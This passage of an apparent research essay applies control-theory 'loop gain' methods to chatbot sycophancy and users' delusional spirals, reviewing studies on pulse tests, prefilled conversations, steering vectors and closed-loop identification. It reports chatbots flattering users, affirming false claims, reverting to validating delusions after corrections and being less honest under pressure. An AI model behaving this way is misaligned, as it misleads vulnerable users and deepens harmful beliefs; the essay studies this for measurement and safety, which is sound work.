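The subtraction is valid only if both rates come from the same kind of comparison. Kaplanski's methods section compares a disturbed run with its undisturbed twin, which matches the floor. However, the paper's formal definition compares the run with its own cluster before the injection, so the subtraction isn't valid under that definition.

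Adding text on any topic might also change a conversation. Off-topic text in the same kind of loop produced disagreement of only 22% to 26%, no higher than the floor. For a similar comparison, a test on chatbots could give some runs a message as long as the pulse but without the extra conviction.

Kaplanski also separated brief movement from lasting change by counting a run as escaped only if it changed cluster at the injection and was still outside its original cluster at the end. When the model could see only the last 12,000 characters, 36% of runs escaped after a 400-token injection, and only about 16% were still in the cluster they had first jumped to. The injected text had dropped out of the model's memory within 10 to 15 steps. When the model could see the full history, the escape rate passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75% to 80% by 1,500. Because the memory rule alone can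 make this much difference, a researcher should test a chatbot with the memory settings its users have.

The way a disturbance enters the loop also matters, because the response to one that overwrites the conversation mostly reflects what the experimenter inserted. In loops where each output entirely replaced the previous text, the injected text became the whole of the next input and changed the result almost every time. When the model saw the injection once but its own output became the next input, disagreement fell to between 12% and 32%.

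These experiments are a useful guide to measurement, but they involved an old model and no human users. They also do not give a loop gain, because movement between clusters is not measured on a scale of validation or belief.

### Pulses, steps and pseudo-random signals

A *sustained step* pushes by the same amount on every trip around the loop, whereas a pulse pushes only once. With an extra 2 points per trip, the excess climbs toward 2/(1 − g), which is 10 at a gain of 0.8 and 5 at 0.6. This final difference is easy to see, but both loops show an excess of 2 after the first trip, and the stronger loop takes about ten trips to reach 90% of its final excess. A step also keeps the user in the disturbed state for as long as the test lasts.

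*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that applied a step disturbance to seven language models by repeating the same false claim, for instance that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of the replies affirmed the claim. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, so a single late reading could have been badly misleading. Because the user repeated the claim regardless of the reply, the test measured the chatbot's response without closing the loop.

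*Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems* (Liu, Zheng et al.) compares a single intervention with a repeated one. Each of nine synthetic users has three 12-turn conversations: one with no intervention, one in which the chatbot gets a safety instruction once, and one in which it gets periodic reminders to stay grounded. The judges score each conversation as a whole. These scores are enough to compare the three policies, but finding the loop gain would require a score for every turn.

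A *pseudo-random on-off signal* switches a small push on and off in an irregular pattern that the researcher fixes in advance. To find the response two trips around the loop after a push, the researcher averages the readings for which the push was on two trips earlier, then subtracts the average of those for which it was off. Repeating this for other numbers of trips gives the same decay curve as a pulse. Because the pattern is irregular, whether the push was on two trips ago is almost unrelated to whether it was on one or three trips ago, so the effects of the other pushes average out. The researcher can therefore use many small pushes instead of a large one.

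The disturbance has to vary in ways that show the effect of the loop gain. A push that never changes gives no decay to observe, and if its strength inside the loop is also unknown, the final level can't separate that strength from the gain. If the push alternates between plus and minus on every trip around the loop, each push cancels most of the one before it. In the linear model, an alternating push of size a produces swings of a/(1 + g), where g is the gain. For a push of 1, the swings are 0.56 at a gain of 0.8 and 0.63 at a gain of 0.6, so the two loops look almost the same, and the stronger one swings slightly less. A steady push of 1 would eventually raise the level by 5 in the stronger loop and 2.5 in the weaker one. A good signal therefore includes long stretches of steady push as well as quick changes, and it runs for longer than the effect of a push takes to fade.

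Doctors have used this method on breathing. Deacon-Diaz and Malhotra describe a test in which Hudgel and colleagues rapidly switched the carbon dioxide in inhaled air between two levels in a pseudo-random pattern and recorded each breath. They could then estimate how strongly breathing responds to carbon dioxide without feedback and how the complete loop responds. People with sleep apnoea differed from the controls only in the response of the complete loop. Hudgel and colleagues attributed this to how breathing affects carbon dioxide, but the patients were obese and the controls lean, which could explain the difference.

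Behavioural researchers have applied pseudo-random signals to physical activity. In the "Just Walk" study, which *Smartphone-Based Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity* summarises, an app gave inactive adults a new step goal every morning. After a 16-day baseline, the goals varied pseudo-randomly over five 16-day cycles, from an easily achievable number to 2.5 times the person's usual steps. People walked 1,500 to 2,650 more steps a day, depending on the statistical model. Besides this change in level, the irregular goals let the researchers estimate how people respond to a change in the goal over the following days.

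The goals must not depend on how the person is doing. *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention*, the protocol for a later walking trial, calls its first experimental phase "open-loop" because the suggested goals follow a schedule whether or not the participant meets them. If the app raised the goal after every good day, good days would cause ambitious goals as well as result from them, and the two effects would be hard to separate. The same problem arises if a researcher pushes a chatbot user harder whenever the user seems receptive.

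*Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)* adds a check that would be useful for chatbots. The study's designers calculated how much the signal varied at high and low frequencies, to see whether it would excite the important ones. They also built the step goals from a cycle that could be repeated exactly, so they could compare a person's responses to it at different times.

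### Many small disturbances at once

*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) shows how to learn about feedback without noticeably moving the system. Its example is a platform that pays freelance suppliers, such as a ride-sharing company. If the company raises pay for a few drivers, more of those drivers turn up. But if it raises pay for everyone, so many turn up that each gets fewer rides, which makes working less attractive. An ordinary A/B test, which gives the new pay to a small random group, misses this correcting feedback and overestimates the effect of raising everyone's pay.

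Wager and Xu instead have the platform raise pay slightly for a random half of all suppliers and lower it by the same amount for the rest. Total supply barely changes, so the comparison reveals how one supplier responds while the market stays still. They call this the marginal response, Δ. The response to a change in everyone's pay is:

Δ / (1 + R)

R is the product of two path gains, the percentage rise in participation when a supplier's pay rises by 1% and the percentage fall in the rate of matching with customers when supply rises by 1%. For example, if the gains were 1.5 and 0.4, R would be 0.6 and the full response would be 1/1.6, or about 63%, of what the A/B test suggests. R measures the strength of a correcting loop, so the divisor is 1 plus R, as it is for an amplifier.

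The paper supports the method with proofs and simulations but has no data from a live market. In one simulation, the platform started with a payment of 30 and quickly reached about 17, close to the best value. Changing everyone's pay from day to day cost much more, because ordinary changes such as the weather could hide the effect of the payment.

A chatbot developer could copy the balanced design by making some replies slightly warmer and others slightly cooler, leaving the average unchanged. The second step is harder to copy because Wager and Xu's platform can calculate R from how it allocates work, whereas no developer has an equivalent formula for how people respond to praise. The developer would instead have to follow the disturbance round the loop. An A/B test that randomises users includes the feedback within a single conversation, since the chatbot and the user both keep responding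 after the change, but it would miss feedback that travels through other people.

### Repeating the test after an intervention

Comparing results from before and after an intervention requires the same pulse, starting conversations, memory settings and scoring, but fresh controls. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that one model, reached through the same access point, behaved in opposite ways in tests two months apart, so controls from the first date would have been useless on the second. The safest design runs the old and new versions side by side. The same study found that conversations with nearly the same average intensity of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn, so matching disturbed runs and controls on their averages isn't enough.

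Changing the measurement method can change the measured loop gain more than the intervention does. In breathing studies, a technique that used a ventilator to make breathing unstable gave loop gains of 0.33 to 0.42, while one that lowered the mask pressure gave 0.7 to 10.6. Similarly, a developer who put the pulse into the user's message in the first test and into the chatbot's reply in the second could make the gain appear to fall.

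Researchers sometimes estimate loop gain before and after a treatment without imposing any disturbance. *Understanding the impact of growth hormone on ventilatory control stability in children* did this using spontaneous sighs during sleep in children with Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder. The researchers required at least three usable sighs per recording and fitted a model of breathing control to the minute before each sigh and the two minutes after. Conversations contain natural disturbances too, such as a friend's objection that the user passes on to the chatbot. But nobody randomises when these happen, and a user may mention the objection because her conviction is already falling.

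### Corrections that faded

Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, disturbed simulated delusional conversations in the safer direction. The simulated users came from Tim Hua's code for *AI induced psychosis*, a 2025 project on how models respond to delusional users. Luthra told the models at the fourth turn to be honest, told them that their replies had made the user more confident, or asked them to assess themselves in mid-conversation. Each of these made the models push back explicitly. But once the simulated user returned to the original claims, the models drifted back to affirming them within a few turns. They could criticise the same claims correctly in isolation, so they didn't lack the knowledge.

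The evidence is limited because Luthra tried most of the interventions on only one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and describes some results as coming from small samples. The summary is also inconsistent about the models, listing Haiku 5.5 among those tested but Haiku 4.5 among those that drifted back.

In the linear model, a correction that fades quickly suggests a weak loop. A correction is a pulse of −10, which fades at the same rate as a pulse of +10, and a strong loop would make it last longer. Fast fading fits a weak loop with a strong drive, such as a simulated user who returns to the delusion whatever the chatbot says. Because the chatbot doesn't influence such a user, there is no complete loop to measure.

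Luthra favors the explanation that the model's own earlier validating replies influence it more than one brief correction does, but hasn't tested this. A direct test would be to edit those replies using the prefilling method and check whether the same correction then lasts longer.

### Disturbing real users

The most informative test would make a chatbot validate some users' false beliefs a little more and measure how much of the extra conviction remained. Even mild versions of this affect people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied flattery in personal conflicts. According to United Nations University, the paper's two experiments involved 1,604 people, and a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot left participants surer they were right and less willing to apologise or seek reconciliation.

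Such a test is hard to justify for delusions because the loop amplifies the pulse. When the gain g is below 1, a pulse of size P has a total effect of P/(1 − g). Ten points of extra conviction add up to 25 over time in a user with a gain of 0.6, and to 100 in a user with a gain of 0.9. If the gain is above 1, the effect grows without limit. The test would therefore do the most harm to the people whose gain most needs measuring, and the researcher can't identify them beforehand. Warning participants would reduce the danger, but people who expect to be misled may respond less, in which case the test would no longer measure their ordinary gain.

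Researchers have nevertheless misled people on purpose in a limited setting. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading one. This is good evidence that chatbots can influence people's beliefs and that some induced errors are reversible, but it does not show that the method is safe for people in a delusional spiral. Some individuals may remain misled even when the average effect is reversed. The participants also started out unsure, whereas a deluded user may be convinced and unwilling to accept correction.

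Researchers can test dangerous pushes on simulated users, because no person is at risk and each conversation can be copied as often as necessary. Simulated users can also keep a conversation going for a long time, whereas Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Delusion* that earlier research on chatbot safety in mental health mostly assessed general therapeutic quality or the detection of a crisis in a single turn. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the posting histories of real Reddit users and had them talk at length with three families of models. Simulated users can replace real ones when the question is how the chatbot responds. But the user's half of the loop is then another language model, and even with a realistic life story, its stated beliefs may not change as a person's would, so a loop gain measured in these conversations describes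 the pair of models rather than a person and a chatbot.

Researchers can give extra corrections to a random half of real users, provided that everyone still receives the ordinary safeguards. Tracking users' conviction afterwards would show how long the correction lasts. It can't show how the loop would amplify a push towards the delusion unless people respond equally strongly to pushes in either direction. That assumption is doubtful, because Costello and colleagues found that arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes in belief than arguing for it did. Some people may also become more convinced when contradicted.

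The remaining option is to randomise among acceptable replies. A chatbot often has several, some a little warmer or more sceptical than others, and the developer could pick one at random and record the choice. This would measure the complete loop with real people in it. The disturbances would have to be small, so the test would need many more conversations. For the same relative precision, a 1-point pulse needs 100 times as many as a 10-point pulse, or 20,000 disturbed runs instead of 200. A large service has that many conversations. But the result would describe the gain around ordinary, acceptable replies, and the gain could be quite different in a conversation like Allan Brooks's, where the chatbot had been calling him a genius for weeks.

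## Can the human half and the AI half be measured separately?

If running the whole loop with real users would be unsafe, a researcher can break the loop, which engineers call opening it, and measure each half separately. The researcher sets one side's behaviour to known values and records how the other side responds, then swaps the sides. Each experiment gives the responding side's path gain, and multiplying the two path gains gives the loop gain.

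### Cutting the loop

To measure the chatbot's half, the researcher scripts the user's messages. Suppose two sets of scripted conversations are identical except for the last message, which is rated 40 for conviction in one set and 60 in the other. If the chatbot's replies average 52 for validation in the first set and 68 in the second, a 20-point increase in conviction has raised validation by 16 points, so the path gain is 16/20, or 0.8.

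For the human half, the researcher holds the chatbot's validation at 30 for a random half of the participants and at 50 for the others, whatever they write. If their next messages average 55 and 65 for conviction, the path gain is (65 − 55)/(50 − 30) = 0.5. Multiplying this by the AI half's gain of 0.8 gives a loop gain of 0.4. These figures are invented. Each experiment needs at least two settings because a path gain is a slope, which can't be calculated from a single setting.

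Measuring the chatbot's half requires no participants, so a developer can repeat it for every new model. If retraining cuts the chatbot's path gain from 0.8 to 0.6, the loop gain falls by a quarter, whatever the human path gain is. This assumes that people respond to the new chatbot as they did to the old one. They may not, because praise could influence them more when it comes from a chatbot that sometimes criticises.

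Measuring the human half requires participants, but an open loop exposes them to less danger because the chatbot's behaviour is fixed and can't amplify their response. If the human path gain is 0.5, for example, a 10-point push adds 5 points to the participant's next message.

The price is precision. If each path gain has an independent error of 20%, their product has an error of about 28%.

### The chatbot's half: recovering from a bad conversation

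In December 2025 Anthropic published two tests of sycophancy in its Claude models. In the first, an automated audit, one Claude model plays a user for dozens of exchanges with the model under test, and another model grades the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusion. The simulated user reacts to each reply, so the feedback loop stays intact and the scores measure the level of each behavior that the two models produce together.

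The second test used *prefilling*, which means giving a model an existing conversation as if it had written the assistant's earlier turns, then grading how it continues. The user's messages are fixed, so the loop is open. Anthropic says prefilling makes it harder for a model to change direction, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

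The audit scores compare each model with Opus 4.1, whereas the recovery rates are shares of a set of conversations, so it would be a mistake to read these results as an 80% improvement on one test and a 90% failure rate on the other. Anthropic also gave the models a broad set of older conversations without filtering it for bad replies, so some may have contained nothing to correct. If only 40% of them had needed correction, Haiku's 37% would have been close to perfect, and Opus's 10% would have meant recovery in a quarter of the conversations that needed it.

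Anthropic attributes the differences between the models to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back, which users can find excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. A second prefilled test gives this explanation some support. When continuing older models' conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Opus 4.5 was better than Sonnet 4.5 at correcting course on self-harm but worse on sycophancy. If it were just more likely to stay consistent with earlier replies, it should have done worse on both. But appropriate behaviour is easier to define in a crisis than in a conversation about someone's business idea, which could explain part of the difference.

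In April 2026, Anthropic ran a more selective test, reported in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Researchers chose real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and gave the opening of each to Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Both were significantly less sycophantic, and Opus 4.7 had half the rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship advice. Choosing conversations this way guarantees that there is something to correct, but it also biases the comparison, because some of the sycophantic replies will have occurred by chance and even the old model would probably do better on a second attempt. A fair comparison would have the old model answer the same openings again.

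Anthropic based training scenarios for the new models on the ways users push back against Claude. It makes no causal claim about this training, because much else changed between the models.

The same study found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those without pushback. This 9-point difference looks more like a path gain, but it mixes Claude's response to pressure with other differences between the conversations, because users chose whether to push back. They did so more often when the subject was relationships, where Claude was more sycophantic anyway, and they had no reason to object if Claude had agreed from the start. Scripting the same objection into half of a set of matched conversations would isolate Claude's response.

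Researchers outside Anthropic can run such tests too. *DelusionEval* (2026) has models continue 677 conversation histories built from transcripts, with 12,591 turns in total, and grades the continuations on 16 behaviours associated with delusional spirals. Realistic length matters because a short history gives a model few earlier replies to stay consistent with.

Anthropic's later reports on its models are less specific about recovery from sycophancy. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as similar to its previous models on prompts about user wellbeing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. That pressure came from instructions to assert claims the model knew to be false, so the finding does not measure how the model responds to a convinced user.

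### Turning prefilling into a path gain

A recovery rate combines the model's response to the user's last message with the self-influence of its own earlier replies. A researcher can separate the two by editing the history, as in this invented example, which gives the average validation in the next reply:

| Chatbot's earlier replies | User's last message rated 30 for conviction | User's last message rated 70 |
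|---|---|---|
| Rated 20 for validation | 20 | 28 |
| Rated 80 for validation | 50 | 58 |

Across a row, a 40-point increase in conviction adds 8 points of validation, so the user-to-chatbot path gain is 0.2. Down a column, a 60-point increase in earlier validation adds 30 points, so the chatbot's self-influence is 0.5. A researcher who compared only the top left cell with the bottom right would find a 38-point difference and might attribute all of it to the user.

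The distinction affects what a developer should fix. A model with these gains barely responds to the user's conviction but will keep validating a delusion once it has started, so the developer would need to weaken the influence of the model's earlier replies on its later ones. Mehta and colleagues found that this self-influence was the dominant pathway in real chat logs from people with delusional beliefs.

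### The human half: fixing what the chatbot does

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, held a chatbot's manner steady for four weeks while 2,028 British adults talked to it every weekday. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity, to strengthen or weaken relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal investment in the user. Five versions of the model ranged from −1, the coldest, to +1, the warmest. They chose steering because participants can't override it as easily as a written instruction. In a separate check with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose linearly with the setting.

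People who talked to the warm versions scored 6 points higher out of 100 on separation distress (sadness when conversations ended) than people who talked to the cold ones, and about 6 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. If the five settings are evenly spaced, the warm and cold versions are 1.5 units apart on average, so each unit of warmth adds about 4 points of distress.

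That is the human half of the loop gain. The AI half is how much warmer an ordinary chatbot becomes as its user grows more attached, a response the steering was meant to prevent. For the product of the two halves to reach 1, the chatbot would have to become a quarter of a unit warmer for each extra point of distress, so four extra points would take it from its default manner to the warmest setting. This seems unlikely for the average user, though some people may respond much more strongly.

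The average slope also obscures a peak in attachment at a setting of +0.5. Attachment was lower at +1, possibly because people found the warmest version uncanny. The path gain therefore changes sign, since extra warmth increases attachment below the peak and reduces it above. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at +0.28, which is below the peak.

The timing of measurement also matters. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while separation distress rose over the month. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and a month later its warmth had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship. A researcher who tested only one conversation would have overestimated how much people like a warm chatbot in the long run and missed the growing attachment.

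Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cut the path from user to chatbot instead of fixing a dose. They gave 557 people a version of a classic reasoning puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them over three rounds, rating their confidence each time. The rule was simply that all three numbers were even, but it is tempting to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". After each guess GPT-5.1 showed another sequence, chosen in a way that depended on the group:

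| How the chatbot chose the next sequence | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By the model's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list prepared in advance | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Participants' guesses had no influence on what the random list showed next, so there was no loop. People who used the default chatbot ended up 62 points more confident than those given the random list, and were about a fifth as likely to be right. Some of that difference may come from uneven dropout, since 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses.

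The 62 points are not a path gain either, because the chatbot's behaviour varied in kind rather than by a measured amount, and nobody measured how its choice of sequences changed with the participant's confidence. Besides removing feedback, the random list also supplied many sequences that happened to contradict narrow guesses.

Measuring the human half by users' average beliefs can hide a chatbot's influence. In Batista and Griffiths' mathematical model, rational users each share a hypothesis with a chatbot and receive examples chosen to fit it, which they believe are unbiased. Each user becomes surer of their own hypothesis, yet the average probability assigned to any hypothesis across all users stays the same. If half the users suspect one false theory and half suspect another, the examples push the two groups in opposite directions and the overall average doesn't move. A researcher who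 tracked average belief in either theory would conclude that the chatbot had no influence. To detect the effect, the researcher would need to track each user's confidence in what that user already believed.

Asking people how much the AI influenced them isn't enough. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had people estimate what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going right, then showed them a simple algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was always accurate, and another guessed about 25 points too high on average. People reported that the accurate one had influenced them more, but the two algorithms had equally large effects.

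Glickman and Sharot hard-coded the algorithms, which made the algorithms fully scripted partners. After 30 trials with the biased algorithm, people's own estimates had risen by about 2 points, which gives a path gain of 0.08. In a follow-up with five blocks of trials, estimates rose by about 5 points, which gives a path gain of 0.2. Both path gains are calculated from the published averages.

### Two studies with both halves on one scale

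Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments lets us calculate the whole loop gain. Fifty people looked briefly at arrays of 12 faces and judged whether each array was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a bias of 3.08 points. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65.33% of the time, a bias of 15.33 points. The AI path gain is 15.33/3.08, or about 5.

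A new group of 50 people then judged faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time, which is almost no bias. Next, they did 300 trials in which they saw the network's answer after giving their own. In these trials they answered "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, a rise of 6.4 points. The human path gain is 6.4/15.33, or about 0.42, and the loop gain is 5 × 0.42, or about 2.1. People had reached 61.44% in the last block of trials, which would make the loop gain 3.7.

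Three further groups help to explain the result. One saw the AI's answers but was told they came from another person, one saw a person's answers, and one saw a person's answers but was told they came from an AI. Each group's loop gain is its shift divided by the original 3.08-point bias, because the partner's own bias cancels when the two path gains are multiplied. The article doesn't report loop gains, so those in the last column are calculated from its figures.

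| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Shift from baseline | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 2.1 |
| AI | Human | 3.85 points | 1.3 |
| Human | AI | 2.49 points | 0.8 |
| Human | Human | 0.85 points, not significant | 0.3 |

Both the AI's answers and its label strengthened the loop. The label matters in any experiment with a scripted partner, because the human path gain depends partly on who people think their partner is.

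A loop gain of 2.1 means that a small bias roughly doubles in one trip around the loop. However, nobody trained a second network on the new group's answers, so the loop never closed, and the people at its start and end were different. A trip also requires training a network and then showing people hundreds of its answers, which takes far longer than exchanging messages. The doubling couldn't continue for long either, because the bias reaches its maximum of 50 points when the network calls every face sad.

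The AI path gain of 5 also depended on how noisy the human answers were. When the researchers trained the network on almost perfectly accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced the 3 points, for a path gain of 1. When they used random labels with the same bias, it classified every face as sad, for a path gain of about 17. If the human path gain stayed at 0.42, accurate labels would lower the loop gain to 0.42. The same people and the same kind of network can therefore form a loop that dies out or grows, depending on the quality of the labels.

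*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured influence in both directions between people and a chatbot. Each of 266 Americans considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should mandate community service. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side, while a control group read a fixed statement. At the start, the person's and chatbot's positions were 3.46 points apart on a 5-point scale. The chatbot moved 1.2 points, while the people who debated it moved 0.12 points more than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

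Dividing each movement by the initial distance gives rough path gains of 0.035 for people and 0.35 for the chatbot, which multiply to a loop gain of about 0.01. When the chatbot had personal information about the participant, people moved 0.18 points and the chatbot moved 1.46, for a loop gain of about 0.02. These gains are again calculated from the published figures. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval for human movement when the chatbot had no personal information, the loop gain would be about 0.05.

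These estimates are less secure than the ones for the faces because each side was responding to the other's changing position. Jiang and colleagues also recorded the size of each change without its direction, so someone who moved away from the chatbot's view counted the same as someone who moved towards it. The control group read an opposing argument, so the comparison removes any influence that a chatbot shares with a written statement. Counting the full 0.87 points that people moved in the standard chatbot group, without subtracting the control group's change, would still give a loop gain of only about 0.09.

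The loop gains of 2.1 and about 0.01 can both be right because the experiments differed. The experiment with the higher gain asked people whether a blurred crowd looked sad, a question they had no stake in, and gave them 300 chances to learn from the AI. In the other, a chatbot argued against people's opinions about schools and privacy. Neither experiment resembles weeks of conversation with a chatbot that agrees with the user.

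### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the results for the human half and the AI half gives a loop gain only if the output of one experiment is the input of the other. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the input was a steering setting and the output was distress. A developer couldn't multiply that result by a sycophancy rate from Anthropic's prefilled tests, because the units wouldn't cancel. Even two scores called "validation" may not be interchangeable if different graders produced them.

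Both halves also have to be measured in the same state of the conversation, known as the operating point. Suppose a chatbot's path gain is 0.3 in a calm conversation and 0.8 in an escalated one, while the human path gain is 0.9 when calm and 0.4 when escalated, because a user who is already convinced can't shift much further. The loop gain is then 0.27 in the calm state and 0.32 in the escalated one. A researcher who measured the chatbot in a prefilled crisis and the humans in a mild laboratory chat would multiply 0.8 by 0.9 and get 0.72, more than double the loop gain in either state. This mismatch is likely because researchers can put a model into an extreme conversation but can't ethically do the same to a person.

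Averaging over people creates an error in the other direction. Suppose half of a chatbot's users have path gains of 0.8 from user to chatbot and 0.9 back, and the other half have 0.2 and 0.1. Each path's average gain is 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25. But the two groups' actual loop gains are 0.72 and 0.02, which average 0.37. The product of averages is too low whenever the people who draw the most validation from a chatbot are also the ones it influences most. The danger is concentrated in the first group, so a researcher should measure both halves of the loop for the same types of user.

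When a speaker's own earlier messages affect their next one, multiplying the effects of the two halves no longer gives the strength of the loop, as in the earlier matrix example. Researchers can still measure the halves separately, but each experiment also has to record this self-influence. They then put all four numbers into the matrix.

A scripted partner can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. A chatbot that gives the same degree of praise whatever the user writes may soon seem not to be listening, and people may stop taking it seriously. Steering reduces this problem because the model still responds to what the user wrote, but it holds only the chosen trait constant. Kirk and colleagues' chatbot could still have become more agreeable about a participant's opinions while its warmth stayed the same, leaving a second feedback loop in place.

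A researcher can check for all of these errors by letting the loop run. If the path gains multiply to 0.4, a 10-point pulse in a closed conversation should leave an excess of about 4 points after one trip and 1.6 after two. If 6 points remain after one trip, the separate experiments have underestimated the loop's gain.

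## Can loop gain be estimated from conversation logs alone?

Conversation logs are the only detailed record of people in real delusional spirals, since no researcher could ethically start one. But when a user's conviction and a chatbot's validation rise together, the log doesn't show how much each raised the other. Engineers call this problem closed-loop identification, which means estimating how the parts of a system respond while the feedback between them is operating.

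### Why ordinary regression misleads

Let y be the user's conviction and m the model's validation, both measured from their averages:

y = b m + e

m = c y + w

Here b is the gain of the path from chatbot to user, c is the gain of the path from user to chatbot, and the loop gain is bc. The term e covers everything else that affects the user, such as a sleepless night, and w covers everything else that affects the chatbot, including its random choice of words. We assume e and w are independent.

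An analyst who wants b might plot y against m and fit a straight line. Solving the two equations shows what goes wrong:

m = (w + c e)/(1 − bc)

y = (b w + e)/(1 − bc)

The user's own disturbance e appears in both, because the chatbot responds to it. The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of y and m divided by the variance of m:

slope = (b var(w) + c var(e)) / (var(w) + c² var(e))

With b = 0.3, c = 0.8 and both variances equal to 1, the slope is 1.1/1.64, or 0.67. That is more than twice the true path gain, b, because the slope also reflects the user's influence on the chatbot. Even if the chatbot had no influence on the user (b = 0), the slope would be 0.49. Collecting more conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

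The slope can also change when the loop doesn't. If calmer users arrive and var(e) falls from 1 to 0.25, the slope drops from 0.67 to 0.43 even though b is still 0.3. A developer who had just released a fix might wrongly attribute the drop to it.

Multiplying the two regression slopes doesn't give the loop gain either. The slope of y on m is 0.67 and the slope of m on y is 1.01, so their product is about 0.68, while the true loop gain is 0.24. This product always equals the squared correlation between y and m, so it can't exceed 1 however strong the loop is.

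Because the user and chatbot take turns, an analyst could compare each user message with the chatbot reply before it, which that message can't have caused. This removes the bias if e is independent from one turn to the next, but moods and sleeplessness last for many messages. If the chatbot has no influence and 80% of the user's disturbance carries over from one message to the next, then with c and the variances as before, the slope of the user's message on the previous reply is still 0.8 × 0.8/1.64, or 0.39.

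### Using the chatbot's randomness as an instrument

The analyst can recover b if part of w, called z, is random and known. Economists call z an instrumental variable. It might be the small random push towards warmer or cooler replies described earlier, if the developer recorded it. One extra point of z raises m by 1/(1 − bc), or 1.316 points, because its effect also travels round the loop. It raises y by b/(1 − bc), or 0.395 points. Dividing 0.395 by 1.316 gives 0.3, the correct value of b. The analyst can estimate this ratio from the data as cov(z, y)/cov(z, m). The rise in m also gives the loop gain directly, since 1 − 1/1.316 = 0.24.

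Ordinary logs don't record such a push, but a developer that still has the model may be able to reconstruct one. The developer could run the model 50 times on the same conversation, average the validation in those replies, and subtract that average from the validation in the reply the user saw. The difference comes from the model's random choice of words, so it can't reflect the user's mood. The developer would need the same model version, instructions and stored memories, which outside researchers rarely have.

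The push must also affect the user only through validation. A random draw that makes a reply more flattering may also make it longer or more vivid, and then the estimate of b includes the effects of length and vividness. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a related problem in a hypothetical experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A therapist assigned to the uncivil one soon steers the exchange back to politeness, while an internet troll trades insults with it. Random assignment identifies the effect of being given the uncivil chatbot but not the effect of incivility itself, because each participant helps determine how uncivil the conversation is.

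### The direct, indirect and joint approaches

Engineers sort the methods of closed-loop identification into three groups, which Forssell and Ljung surveyed in *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999).

The *direct approach* ignores the feedback. The analyst fits a model that predicts the user's messages from what came before, without using any outside signal or knowledge of how the chatbot works. The model must also describe how the disturbance e persists over time. Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* illustrates this with 10,000 samples from a feedback loop. A model with the right form for the system gave a biased estimate when its description of the noise was too simple, and an accurate one when that description was correct.

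In the *indirect approach*, the analyst measures how the whole loop responds to a known outside signal, then uses what is already known about one half to calculate the other. In the example above, the user's response to z with the loop running is R = b/(1 − bc) = 0.395. If the developer has measured c = 0.8 in scripted conversations, then b = R/(1 + cR) = 0.3. Any error in c carries over to b. If the developer wrongly believed that c was 0.4, the estimate of b would be 0.34.

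The *joint input-output approach* treats the user's messages and the chatbot's as two responses to the same outside signal and divides one response by the other. This is the instrumental-variable calculation, and it doesn't require the value of c.

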